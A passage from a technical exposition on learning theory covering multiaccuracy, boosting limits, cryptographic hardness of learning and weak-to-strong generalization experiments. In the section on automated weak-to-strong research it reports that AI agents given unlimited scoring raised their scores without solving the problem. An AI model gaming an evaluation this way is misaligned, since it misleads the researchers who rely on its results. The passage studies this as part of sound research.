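The process stops when no rule in C has a correlation of α or more with the residual. If C also contains the negative of each of its rules, then |E[(y − b)c]| is below α for every c in C, and b is called *multiaccurate*. If c is 1 for mail from one group of senders and 0 for all other mail, multiaccuracy means the group's average score is close to the fraction of its mail that is spam.

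How close a group's average score must be to the truth depends on the size of the group. For the hospital that sends 1% of the mail, |E[(y − b)c]| can't exceed 0.01, so multiaccuracy with α = 0.05 guarantees nothing about its messages. Keeping the hospital's average score within ten percentage points of the truth requires α = 0.001, which raises the bound on the number of improvements from 100 to 250,000.

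Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, applied the method to existing classifiers without access to their inner workings. Earlier research had found that commercial systems for detecting gender in photographs were about 90% accurate overall, but that accuracy differed by as much as 34 percentage points between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. Kim and colleagues used simple regression methods to search for patterns in a classifier's residuals, and corrected its scores each time they found one. In gender detection, income prediction and a partly simulated medical task, accuracy improved for minority groups even though the algorithm had no data on who belonged to them. Accuracy changed little for groups on which the classifier had already done well. In the gender task, the search worked better on image features from a separately trained network than on the classifier's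 own internal features. A search that finds nothing may therefore have missed mistakes that its features can't represent.

More basically, a filter can be multiaccurate and still useless, as an example from Casacuberta and colleagues shows. Suppose each email consists of three random bits and is spam if at least two of them are 1, and let C contain every rule that looks only at the first two bits. A filter that flips the third bit and then applies the majority rule is always right when the first two bits are equal and always wrong when they differ, so its accuracy is 50%. For any fixed values of the first two bits, its errors in the two directions cancel, so no rule in C correlates with the residual and the filter is perfectly multiaccurate. But the rule in C that marks an email as spam when its first bit is 1 is right 75% of the time.

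Reprocessing the filter's output can't help, because exactly half of the mail it marks as spam is spam, as is exactly half of the mail it lets through. A search for improvements that starts from this filter stops immediately. The filter's squared error is 0.5, so a search that started from a constant score of 1/2 would never reach it.

Multiaccuracy alone gives a useful guarantee when the best rule in C is very accurate. Casacuberta and colleagues show that if the best rule has correlation α, a perfectly multiaccurate predictor has correlation at least 2α − 1, so its error is at most twice that of the best rule. If the best rule is 90% accurate, the predictor is at least 80% accurate, but if the best rule is 75% accurate, the bound guarantees only 50%, the same as random guessing.

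The missing property is *calibration*, which means that among all the emails with a score of v, a fraction v are spam. On its own it is also weak, since a constant score of 1/2 is calibrated whenever half the mail is spam. The two properties together are much stronger. Suppose b has both exactly, and its verdict is spam when b(x) is above 1/2. Then for every rule c in C,

cor(c) = E[c(2y − 1)] = E[c(2b − 1)] ≤ E|2b − 1| = cor(verdict).

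The second equality follows from multiaccuracy, and the inequality holds because c lies between −1 and +1. The last equality follows from calibration, which makes a verdict on mail with score v right with probability v or 1 − v, whichever is larger. The filter's verdicts are therefore at least as accurate as the best rule in C. If both properties hold only up to an error τ, this guarantee weakens by at most 4τ in correlation, which is two percentage points of accuracy when τ = 0.01.

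In the three-bit example, calibration replaces both of the filter's scores with 1/2. The rule that uses the first bit then has a correlation of 0.25 with the residual, and the search can continue.

Feldman's booster already contained part of this idea. Without a step that Feldman calls balancing, its error could be twice that of the best rule, the same factor that multiaccuracy gives. The balancing step tests whether the opposite of the current verdict is correlated with the residual, which happens when the scores are too confident. The proof above needs calibration only to rule out this correlation.

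Casacuberta and colleagues put the number of calls to the weak learner at about 1/β², with or without calibration over the whole population. *Multicalibration*, which requires calibration within every group in C, takes about 1/(τ²β⁴) calls. For τ = 0.05 and β = 0.02, that is about 2.5 billion calls instead of 2,500, ignoring constants.

### Which baselines are worth beating

A predictor can beat a baseline and still be no better than one that ignores its input. In *Of Dice and Games*, Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2025) worked out when this happens. As in classic boosting, they assume that some rule in the class labels everything correctly and that the weak learner's guarantee holds on every distribution. They call a guarantee *trivial* if a random guess that ignores the input can always achieve it, and *boostable* if any learner that has it can be boosted to arbitrarily small loss. An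 *intermediate* guarantee is neither trivial nor boostable.

With two labels, there are no intermediate guarantees. Suppose discarding a legitimate email costs w₊ and letting spam through costs w₋. A guesser that calls each email spam with probability p pays p·w₊ on average for a legitimate email and (1 − p)·w₋ for a spam one. The worse of these is smallest when they are equal, and its value is then

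V = w₊w₋/(w₊ + w₋).

A learner can be boosted if its guaranteed average cost is below V, the lowest average cost that random guessing can guarantee. A guarantee of V or more is trivial. When both kinds of error cost 1, V is 1/2. If discarding a legitimate email costs 1 and missing a spam email costs 0.1, V is about 0.091. A guaranteed cost of 0.095 is then trivial, because marking a random one-eleventh of the mail as spam costs at most about 0.091 on average. That guarantee would still beat both a fair coin, which can cost 0.5, and a filter that lets everything through, which can cost 0.1.

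The booster uses V to turn the weak rules' votes into a label. If the weak learner's cost is always below V, the minimax theorem gives voting weights whose average cost is below V on every training email. For each email, the booster computes what the vote would cost if the email were spam and if it were legitimate. No split of the vote can make both costs lower than V, so the true label is the one with the lower cost. If discarding a legitimate email costs 1 and letting spam through costs 0.1, an email that gets only 10% of its votes for spam is spam, because that split would cost 0.10 if the email were legitimate and 0.09 if it were spam. Discarding legitimate mail costs so much more that the weak rules rarely vote for spam, so even a 10% share is strong evidence.

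A guarantee can also limit the two kinds of mistake separately. Let z₊ be the largest fraction of all mail that the filter may wrongly discard, and z₋ the largest fraction that may be spam it misses. Bressan and colleagues show that this guarantee is boostable exactly when √z₊ + √z₋ < 1. Limits of 1% and 80% satisfy this condition, with a sum of about 0.994, although the filter may be wrong on 81% of the mail. Raising the second limit to 81% makes the guarantee trivial. For example, if 90% of the mail is spam, marking a random tenth of all mail as spam gives exactly those two error rates.

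The guarantee must also apply to the same kind of mistake on every distribution. *Generalized Adaptive Boosting and the Geometry of Mistakes* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that never makes one kind of mistake and makes the other on at most half of the mail. Such a learner can be boosted if the kind it avoids is fixed. If the kind may depend on the distribution, the guarantee is trivial, since always predicting the more common label achieves it. The paper's booster works without advance knowledge of which guarantee the weak learner satisfies, and it calls the weak learner only slightly more often than AdaBoost does.

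With three or more labels, some guarantees can be boosted only partway. For k labels, the thresholds for ordinary error are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to (k − 1)/k, and an error guarantee between two thresholds can in general be boosted only down to the lower one. Suppose a program sorts mail into ten folders and is guaranteed to be right 15% of the time, while a random guess is right 10% of the time. Boosting can produce a vote in which the correct folder always gets at least 15% of the weight. At most six folders can have that much, so the program can discard the other four and guess among the six, which raises its accuracy only from 15% to 16.7%. Boosting to near-perfect accuracy requires a guaranteed accuracy above 50%.

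These thresholds describe what boosting can do with a weak learner, whatever the class. A companion paper, *A Fine-grained Characterization of PAC Learnability* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2025), determines which error levels are achievable for a given class when computing time is unlimited. For each pair of labels, the answer depends on whether the rules in the class can assign those two labels in every combination on arbitrarily large sets of emails. If they can, no amount of data lets a learner do better on that pair than a random guess, and the limit is again √z₁ + √z₂ ≥ 1. A class might allow a program to recognise fraud almost perfectly but do no better than chance at telling personal mail from advertising.

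## When finding an advantage is computationally hard

The limits that Bressan and colleagues found apply even to learners with unlimited computing time. A learner restricted to polynomial time can also fail because no efficient algorithm can find a predictor noticeably better than a coin flip, even when some rule predicts every label correctly and a few thousand examples are enough to identify it. Boosting cannot help in such cases because it needs a weak learner to start from.

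### Labels that look like coin flips

A *pseudorandom function* is a family of rules f_k, one for each secret key k. Anyone with the key can compute f_k(x) quickly, but without it no efficient algorithm can distinguish the labels f_k(x) from independent coin flips, even if it chooses the inputs. Cryptographers know how to build such a family from any one-way function.

Suppose the spam rule is f_k for some 128-bit key k. There are 2^128 candidate rules, so by the bound for finite sets of rules, about 9,600 labelled emails are enough for 99% accuracy, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure. A learner with unlimited time would try every key and keep one that fits the labels.

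Suppose an efficient learner L trains on m random emails and then labels a fresh one correctly with probability at least 1/2 + γ. We can use L to attack the function. Given an unknown function g, we draw m + 1 random inputs, look up their labels, train L on the first m, and test it on the last.

- If g is f_k, then L is right with probability at least 1/2 + γ.
- If g is a truly random function, the last label is a coin flip about which L has no information, unless the same input already turned up in training. That has probability at most m/2^n, so L is right with probability at most 1/2 + m/2^n.

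With n = 100 and a million training emails, m/2^n is below 10^(−24). Repeating the experiment some multiple of 1/γ² times therefore shows whether g is pseudorandom or truly random. No efficient algorithm can tell the two apart, so L cannot exist for any γ that is at least one over a polynomial in n.

Both the emails and the key are random in this argument, so the learner fails on typical targets and under the simplest possible distribution. In the notation of the weak agnostic learner's definition, α is 1, but no efficient learner can guarantee a noticeable β.

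Kearns and Valiant proved results of this kind for much simpler classes in 1989. The functions to be learned decrypt messages in a public-key system such as RSA, where anyone can encrypt but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt. An attacker can therefore make training data by encrypting random messages and labelling each encrypted message with the last bit of the original. A learner with a noticeable advantage on this data could guess the last bits of other people's messages better than chance. Cryptographers had already shown that, for RSA, this is enough to recover whole messages.

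Decrypting RSA from the encrypted number alone takes a fairly complicated circuit, so Kearns and Valiant put part of the computation into the examples. Along with the encrypted number x, each example lists x², x⁴, x⁸ and so on, modulo the public number N. Anyone can compute these powers. Decrypting x then only requires multiplying the right ones together, which a polynomial-size Boolean formula can do. So if RSA is secure, no efficient algorithm can weakly learn Boolean formulas. They proved the same for finite automata, which read a string once from left to right with limited memory, and for threshold circuits with a constant number of layers, which are a simple kind of neural network.

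These theorems put no restriction on the form of the learner's output. According to Blanc and colleagues, Kearns and Valiant considered the learnability of a class unresolved until someone found either an efficient algorithm or a hardness proof with no such restriction.

### Parity with noise

Cryptographers design their functions to be unpredictable, so it is more surprising that a rule based on counting words can also defeat every known efficient algorithm. One such rule labels an email spam if it contains an odd number of words from a secret set S. This kind of rule is called a *parity*, and with n possible words there are 2^n parities. We model the emails as uniformly random strings of n bits.

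Learning the parity is easy if every label is correct. Each email gives one linear equation, modulo 2, in n unknowns that record which words are in S. Gaussian elimination, which adds equations to cancel unknowns, solves m such equations in time proportional to mn², the figure that *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) uses. For n = 1,000, slightly more than 1,000 emails and about a billion steps are enough.

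If each label is flipped independently with probability 10%, the right parity still agrees with about 90% of the labels, a correlation of 0.8, while every other parity agrees with about half. By Hoeffding's inequality, a wrong parity agrees with at least 70% of m labels with probability at most e^(−0.08m), and the same bound applies to the right one agreeing with 70% or fewer. The chance that any of the 2^1000 parities ends up on the wrong side of 70% is therefore at most 2^1000·e^(−0.08m). This is below 0.001 once m reaches 8,751, so a modest sample still determines the right parity.

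Finding the correct parity is much harder. There are 2^1000 parities, too many to check, and Gaussian elimination fails because a single wrong label among the 1,000 equations can corrupt the solution. The chance that all 1,000 labels are correct is about 2 × 10^(−46). Adding equations together also compounds the noise, since the sum of k noisy labels has a correlation of only 0.8^k with the correct sum.

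The best known algorithms descend from one by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, which cancels unknowns with as few additions as possible. For n = 1,000, it could work like this:

1. Collect about 2^128 examples and divide the 1,000 positions into eight blocks of 125.
2. Group the examples by their first block, and within each group add one example to all the others. The first block of every sum is now zero.
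3. Do the same for the next six blocks. About 2^125 sums remain, and only the last 125 positions still matter.
4. Test all 2^125 parities on those positions together, with a fast Fourier transform.

Each remaining sum combines up to 128 original examples, so its label has a correlation of at least 0.8^128, or about 4 × 10^(−13). That is tiny, but 2^125 sums are more than enough to detect it. The procedure takes roughly 2^130 steps, which would take a machine doing 10^18 steps a second about 3,000 times the age of the universe. In general, the running time grows like 2^(n/log n), up to a constant factor in the exponent. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) uses the standard assumption that no randomized polynomial-time algorithm recovers a random parity with constant probability once n is large.

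The difficulty depends on the errors being independent. Imagine that the emails arrive in pairs and that the two labels in a pair are never both wrong. If a₁ and a₂ are the emails, y₁ and y₂ their labels and s the secret as a string of bits, then

(y₁ + a₁·s)(y₂ + a₂·s) = 0 modulo 2,

because each bracket is 1 only when that label is wrong. Multiplying out gives an equation with no noise in it at all. We can treat every product sᵢsⱼ as a separate unknown, which leaves a linear system in about 500,000 unknowns, and elimination works again. *Toward Quantum Advantage in Learning Parities with Structured Noise* (2026) bounds the time for a related attack when the errors satisfy a polynomial equation of degree d. The bound is proportional to (n^d + log(1/ε))·2^d·n^(2d+1), where ε is the chance of failure, so it is polynomial for any fixed d.

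### Why averages don't find the parity

Perhaps a learner could settle for a predictor that is only slightly correlated with the hidden parity. A short calculation shows how rare such predictors are. Write bits as +1 and −1, so that the parity χ_S(x) is the product of the bits of x in S. Two different parities multiply to give a third, which is +1 on exactly half of all inputs, so the correlation between them is zero. Take any fixed guess h with values between −1 and +1, and let c_S be its correlation with χ_S. Then

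0 ≤ E[(h − Σ c_S χ_S)²] = E[h²] − Σ c_S²,

where the sums run over all 2^n parities. The squared correlations therefore add up to at most 1. (They add up to exactly E[h²], which is Parseval's identity.) If h has a correlation of 0.01 or more with N parities, in either direction, then 0.0001 × N is at most 1, and N is at most 10,000. With n = 1,000, the chance that a fixed guess is this useful for a random parity is about 10^(−297).

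A learner that used the data to find a predictor h with correlation 0.01 could also find the parity itself. The Goldreich-Levin algorithm evaluates h on inputs of its choice and quickly lists every parity that correlates with h at least that strongly. The list is short, by the calculation above, and a few thousand fresh emails are enough to pick out the right parity. Finding a small advantage is therefore about as hard as finding the parity, even though a predictor with an advantage of 0.4 over a coin flip exists.

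The same calculation rules out a large family of learning methods without any unproven assumption. In the *statistical query* model, which Kearns introduced in 1993, the learner chooses a function q(x, y) with values between −1 and +1 and receives only its average over the data, accurate to within a tolerance τ, instead of individual examples. Since y is +1 or −1, any q has the form a(x) + y·b(x). The average of a(x) is the same for every target, and the average of y·b(x) is the correlation between b and the hidden parity, which is less than 0.01 for all but at most 10,000 parities. With τ = 0.01, the average of a(x) alone is a valid answer for all the others, so the learner can't use it to tell which of them is the target. A billion queries eliminate at most 10^13 of the 10^301 parities.

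Many practical methods use data mainly through averages. Gradient descent on large batches averages the effect of each weight on the loss, and a search for a rule that correlates with a filter's residual averages the products of the two. A tolerance of 0.01 is about the sampling error from 10,000 examples. Methods that rely only on averages of that precision fail on parities, even when every label is correct. The bound doesn't apply to Gaussian elimination because it works with exact individual examples.

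This also helps explain the effect of noise. Kearns showed that statistical query learners tolerate random label flips, because 10% noise multiplies the average of y·b(x) by 0.8 and the learner can divide by 0.8. Elimination can't correct for noise this way. However, some classes can be learned efficiently from noisy labels but not from statistical queries. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman's algorithm learns noisy parities that use only the first log n·log log n bits in polynomial time, and no statistical query method can do so with polynomially many queries and a tolerance of one over a polynomial.

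### Word-weight filters with a few wrong labels

Spam filters based on word weights are *halfspaces*, which are far more practical for this task than parities. Linear programming learns halfspaces easily, and an efficient algorithm can still learn them when labels flip at random. They become hard to learn when the wrong labels may follow any pattern, as in agnostic learning.

In 2006, two groups (Guruswami and Raghavendra; Feldman, Gopalan, Khot and Ponnuswami) proved that finding an advantage is hard for learners that must output a halfspace. Even if some halfspace is right on 99% of a sample, finding one that is right on 51% is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for every problem in NP. The same is true if 99% is raised to any figure below 100% and 51% is lowered to any figure above 50%.

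Restricting the form of a learner's output can make learning hard even when predicting well is easy. Blanc and colleagues give an example from Pitt and Valiant, in which a filter must give every word a weight of 0 or 1. Finding such a filter is intractable unless RP = NP, where RP is the set of problems that efficient randomized algorithms can solve with errors in only one direction. But if the weights can take other values, linear programming quickly finds a filter that predicts just as well.

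Daniely (2015), in *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces*, removed the restriction. Even when some halfspace has an error as small as any chosen positive constant, say 0.1%, and the learner may output any predictor, reaching an error of 1/2 − 1/n^c is still hard for every fixed c. With n = 1,000 and c = 1, that would mean it is hard to reach 50.1% accuracy on mail that some word-weight filter classifies with 99.9% accuracy.

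The theorem assumes that random *K-XOR formulas* are hard to refute. Such a formula is a long list of equations, each giving the sum, modulo 2, of K out of n variables. When the right-hand sides are random and there are enough equations, no assignment satisfies many more than half of them. Strongly refuting the formula means certifying this efficiently. A formula that some hidden assignment nearly satisfies is instead an instance of noisy parity with only K words in each email.

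A learner could be used to refute random formulas. The reduction turns each equation into an example whose label is the equation's right-hand side, encoded so that an assignment satisfying nearly all the equations corresponds to a halfspace that predicts nearly all the labels. It then trains the learner on half of the examples and tests it on the rest. If the formula is random, the labels are coin flips and the test accuracy stays near 50%. If some assignment satisfies nearly all the equations, the learner must show an advantage, so a test accuracy near 50% certifies that no such assignment exists.

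*Agnostic Learning by Refuting* (2017) shows that the connection also holds in reverse. An efficient agnostic learner needs essentially as many examples as an efficient test of whether labels correlate with some rule in the class or are pure noise. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's*, had applied the refutation method to rules such as "spam if it contains both of these words, or all three of those", using random K-SAT formulas in place of K-XOR.

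Later versions of the halfspace theorem assume that lattice problems are hard, as does much of post-quantum cryptography (systems designed to withstand quantum computers). The connection is through *learning with errors* (LWE), which *TAPAS* (2025) describes as recovering a secret vector s from many pairs (a, b), where b is the product a·s plus noise, modulo q. LWE resembles noisy parity, but with a larger modulus and small errors instead of flips. Regev proved in 2005 that solving random LWE instances would give a quantum algorithm for approximating the shortest vectors in *every* lattice, so if that lattice problem is hard in the worst case, LWE is hard in the typical case.

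Tiegel used this in 2023 to prove that, if those worst-case lattice problems are hard, efficient learners can't noticeably beat a coin flip even when the best halfspace's error shrinks towards zero as n grows. The result is weaker for Gaussian inputs, where getting within ε of the best halfspace's error takes roughly n^(1/ε²) time. This is slow for small ε but polynomial for any fixed ε.

### Why P ≠ NP has not been enough

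All these results on learners with unrestricted outputs assume more than P ≠ NP. Proving them from NP-hardness would need a *reduction*, a procedure that turns a logic puzzle into distributions over labelled examples, runs a learner on them, and solves the puzzle using the resulting predictors. Applebaum, Barak and Xiao showed in 2008 why nobody had found one. According to Blanc and colleagues, a reduction of a standard type that fixes all its learning problems in advance would imply that the polynomial hierarchy, a tower of complexity classes built on NP, collapses. Most complexity theorists think the hierarchy does not collapse.

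*Witness Encryption and NP-hardness of Learning* (Goldberg and Kabanets, 2025) gives a second form of the barrier, for agnostic learning of circuits. If a suitable reduction exists and NP problems are hard on average, then one-way functions exist, at least for infinitely many input lengths. Nobody knows how to prove that average-case hardness in NP gives one-way functions. Such a reduction would help because it has to generate its examples efficiently, and efficiently generated examples that are hard to learn are close to what cryptography needs. Goldberg and Kabanets point out that the theorem applies to a single reduction that works for every polynomial limit on the size of the learner's output, so it doesn't rule out using a separate reduction for each limit.

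Blanc and colleagues avoided the barrier in 2025 by limiting the number of examples. In their class, the labels reveal bits of an encoded solution to a puzzle. Suppose a fast learner needs only s examples. To solve a given puzzle, we choose s random positions in the encoded solution, try all 2^s possible settings of the bits there, and run the learner on each. One setting has the right labels, so the resulting predictor gives most of the encoded solution. The error-correcting code repairs the rest, and we can check whether the result solves the puzzle. With s = 20, this takes about a million runs. If s grows like log n, the number of runs is polynomial, so a fast learner would give every NP problem an efficient randomized algorithm.

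These are the first NP-hardness results for learning a class of small circuits with no restriction on the output, and a modified version holds even under the uniform distribution. But they apply only when examples are scarce, because the technique would take 2^n runs with on the order of n examples.

The paper also gave sharper figures under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving 3-SAT puzzles with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some c > 0. Under that hypothesis, learning from a small multiple of n examples would still have taken exponential time. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presented a proof that the hypothesis is false. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm's exponent is about n·log log n/√(log n), which grows slightly more slowly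 than n. The same method speeds up the simulation of nondeterministic machines in general, which rules out the stronger assumption that Blanc and colleagues used for still larger gaps.

The refutation does limited damage to their result, because their theorem works with any lower bound on running time as its premise. The new algorithm doesn't rule out that some problem solvable in nondeterministic linear time takes 2^(n^0.9) steps. If one does, learning from about n^0.9 examples still takes time exponential in n^0.9. The result based on RP ≠ NP needs no change. The refutation also doesn't help anyone learn in practice, since Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

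Goldberg and Kabanets instead looked for a condition equivalent to NP-hardness of learning, and their answer is *witness encryption*, in which anyone who knows a solution to a public puzzle can decrypt a message, but nobody can if the puzzle has no solution. Suppose we encrypt many random bits this way and use each encrypted bit as an example, labeled with the original bit. If the puzzle has a solution, a small circuit with that solution built in predicts every label; otherwise, no small circuit does noticeably better than a coin flip. Deciding whether any advantage exists is therefore as hard as solving the puzzle.

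Goldberg and Kabanets also prove the converse for reductions of a particular form. Cryptographers have plausible candidates for witness encryption, which is evidence that unrestricted agnostic learning is NP-hard. Without any assumption, Goldberg and Kabanets prove that agnostically learning circuits of size s is NP-hard when the output may be larger than s only by a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of n.

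### Which assumptions still stand

Assumptions behind hardness results sometimes turn out to be false. When Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz listed their open problems in 2014, the only proof that halfspaces are hard to learn agnostically to within a constant factor used a much stronger assumption about refutation than theirs. In 2015, Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer found refutation algorithms that falsified assumptions from the work behind that proof. Daniely's theorem instead derives the hardness of learning halfspaces from an assumption about K-XOR.

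In late 2026, Anthropic raised doubts about lattice assumptions by announcing a quantum algorithm for *structured* lattices, whose extra algebraic symmetry makes encryption faster. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, puts the running time at n^(O(log n)) for some versions of LWE on these lattices. At current key sizes, the attack takes far more computation than older ones. But Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concluded that two widely used structured forms of LWE no longer count as hard for quantum computers.

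Tiegel's theorem relies on unstructured lattices, where Anthropic found no better attack. CIRG considers the findings evidence in favour of unstructured systems, because some of the findings strengthen the theory behind those systems. Separately, *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE* (Hu, 2026) does concern unstructured LWE, and proves a running time of 2^(Θ(n/ln ln n)) for certain ranges of modulus and noise. At n = 1,000, ln ln n is about 1.9, so this is far from the polynomial time that would undermine the learning results.

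The cipher AES is one candidate for a pseudorandom function. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported a better attack on a version of AES with some of its scrambling rounds removed. The attack did not affect any production systems.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so it is unknown whether the weaknesses affect any assumption behind the learning results. They said the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, and are unrelated to the lattice papers, so the lattice-based halfspace theorem is probably unaffected. It is unclear whether they affect RSA, on which Kearns and Valiant relied, though a large enough quantum computer could already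 break RSA in theory.

If RSA were weak, we would lose one argument that no algorithm can learn Boolean formulas efficiently, but that would not by itself give us such an algorithm. The general result about polynomial-size circuits is less vulnerable because it needs only some one-way function to exist, and breaking one candidate would not rule out the others. Results about simple, natural classes such as halfspaces are more vulnerable because they depend on particular problems being hard.

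### What extra information can do

Most of these theorems concern a learner that receives random examples with final labels. Some of the hard problems become easy if the learner can ask for labels on inputs it chooses. In noisy parity, the learner can test whether word i is in S by asking for the label of a random email, then asking again with word i added or removed. The correct labels differ exactly when word i is in S. If each answer is independently wrong 10% of the time, the comparison is right 82% of the time, and a majority vote over 68 random emails is wrong with probability at most one in a million. Testing all 1,000 words takes 136,000 queries, with at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of any mistake, whereas learning from random examples took around 2^130 steps.

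Kearns and Valiant showed that finite automata are also hard to learn from random examples if RSA is secure, but Angluin had already found an efficient algorithm in 1987 that learns them with queries.

Queries don't help against pseudorandom functions, which are by definition secure against attackers who choose the inputs. Feldman proved in 2009 that they don't help with agnostic learning under arbitrary distributions either, which covers Daniely's halfspaces. In agnostic learning, the guarantee concerns only emails that arrive, and all other strings can have arbitrary labels, so answers about strings the learner invents may be useless. Someone also has to label those strings, and a random mixture of words may not be recognisable as spam or legitimate mail.

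Showing the learner how each label was determined can help more. With an intersection of two halfspaces, the obstacle was that the learner couldn't tell from a legitimate email's label which test the email had failed. If every training email came with both test results, linear programming could fit each test separately.

In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026) study this kind of supervision for the step-by-step reasoning of language models. In their main example, a single halfspace is applied to the last d bits of a string and its output is appended to the string. This is repeated T times, and the last bit is the answer. On the order of d² final answers are enough to determine the target to any fixed accuracy, but learning from final answers alone is computationally hard under cryptographic assumptions. If the training data include every intermediate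 bit, each step is a correctly labelled example for the same halfspace, and linear programming can learn it efficiently.

This works when all the reasoning comes from one source. Joshi and colleagues consider two sources that always reach the same correct answer by different steps, each covering a different part of the inputs. The learner knows which source wrote each training example, so it can fit one halfspace per source, but on a new input it doesn't know which one to use. If the division between the sources is hard to learn, the learner may be unable to get even a small constant advantage on the final answer. They prove this when the number of steps grows faster than log d·log log d, assuming that worst-case lattice problems are hard for quantum computers. Another cryptographic assumption, about pseudorandom generators in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits, gives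 the same result for any number of steps that grows with d.

Real collections of reasoning data are often mixed in this way. MathInstruct, for example, combines 13 sets of worked solutions, and similar questions in it may be answered with an explanation in words or with an executable program. Joshi and colleagues show that when such a mixture doesn't record its sources, even a very large pool of correct solutions can be hard to learn from, although a small part of it from a single source would be enough. A learner avoids this problem if it can choose which source to get solutions from as it learns. Their algorithm for this setting reaches any desired accuracy in polynomial time, and the number of worked solutions it needs from each source doesn't depend on how small the final error has to be.

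## Learning from a supervisor weaker than the student

Joshi and colleagues assumed that every source of worked solutions reaches the correct answer. In weak-to-strong generalization, the newer sense of "weak-to-strong", the labels come from a model that is often wrong, and the student has no correct labels to check them against. In experiments, students still often become more accurate than their teachers, but whether they do depends heavily on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes.

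### The 2023 experiment

Burns and colleagues let a small language model play the part of the human supervisor, and trained three models for each task:

1. The weak supervisor is a small pretrained model, fine-tuned (trained further) on correct labels. It then labels a fresh set of examples.
2. The strong student is a large pretrained model, fine-tuned on the supervisor's labels.
3. The strong ceiling is the same large model, fine-tuned on correct labels.

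They measured success by the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the old spam filter is 95% accurate, and the large model reaches 99% accuracy when trained on correct labels and 97% when trained on the filter's labels, the PGR is (97 − 95)/(99 − 95), or 50%. A student only as accurate as its supervisor has a PGR of zero.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. Students beat their supervisors in nearly every combination, but by very different amounts:

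| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | above 20% even for very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | an extra reward for confidence raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% at the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | near zero for the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | training models of intermediate size in between |
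| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | about 10%, almost never above 20% | first training on the replies without the preferences, which added 10 to 20 points |

The confidence reward makes the student more likely to keep its own prediction even when the supervisor's label differs, but it slightly worsened the performance of smaller students. The poor result on chatbot replies matters most for alignment, because companies train assistants with models that predict human preferences.

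Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes, although they had more capacity to copy them. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data. Stopping training at the best point would have added about 15 points of performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language tasks and 5 on the preference task, but finding that point requires correct labels.

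Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why the results may be too optimistic. Pretraining on human text teaches a model to predict what people will say, so a future model may easily imitate a human supervisor's mistakes. The students in these experiments, however, had not been taught to imitate small language models. The pretraining text also contained many examples of people doing the tasks well, but future pretraining text won't contain examples of superhuman performance. The researchers tested the second concern with image models, and a student pretrained without class labels still did much better than AlexNet, the older network that supervised it.

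### Searching for better methods with AI agents

By 2026 AI agents could do much of this research themselves. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, ran nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 on the problem in parallel. The supervisor model had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. The main task was again to predict which chatbot reply people prefer. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. They never saw the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back a PGR score.

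Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. One of their methods, which scored 0.78, estimates how often the weak model is wrong on different kinds of examples. It uses Bayes' rule to combine these error rates with the strong model's preference before training, then trains the student on the corrected labels.

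The score of 0.97 is hard to interpret because the agents had unlimited scoring and could tune their methods to the test set. Some also raised their scores without solving the problem, in ways Wen and colleagues had not foreseen. Testing the methods on other tasks is fairer. The best method also worked for checking mathematics and code, while a second worked for mathematics but not code. When the researchers applied the corrected-label method to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. They had tried only one simple way of eliciting the larger model's preferences, and suspected that it had worked poorly.

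### The misfit theorem

The experiments don't explain why a student trained to match wrong labels should end up closer to the truth than its supervisor. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves that this must happen under certain conditions.

Let f(x) be the correct score for email x and g(x) the teacher's score. Let V be the set of scoring rules that the student can learn. The theorem requires V to be *convex*, which means that if V contains two rules, it also contains every weighted average of them. The student learns the rule s in V that is closest to the teacher, in the sense that E[(s − g)²] is as small as possible. This remaining disagreement is the *misfit*. If V contains f, then

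E[(s − f)²] ≤ E[(g − f)²] − E[(s − g)²].

The student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the misfit. If the teacher's squared error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15.

For the proof, move s a small fraction t of the way towards f. By convexity, the new rule s + t(f − s) is still in V, so it can't be closer to g than s is:

E[(s − g + t(f − s))²] ≥ E[(s − g)²].

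Expanding the left side and cancelling gives 2t·E[(f − s)(s − g)] + t²·E[(f − s)²] ≥ 0. Dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero leaves E[(f − s)(s − g)] ≥ 0. Since f − g = (f − s) + (s − g),

E[(f − g)²] = E[(f − s)²] + E[(s − g)²] + 2E[(f − s)(s − g)],

and the last term is not negative, which proves the theorem.

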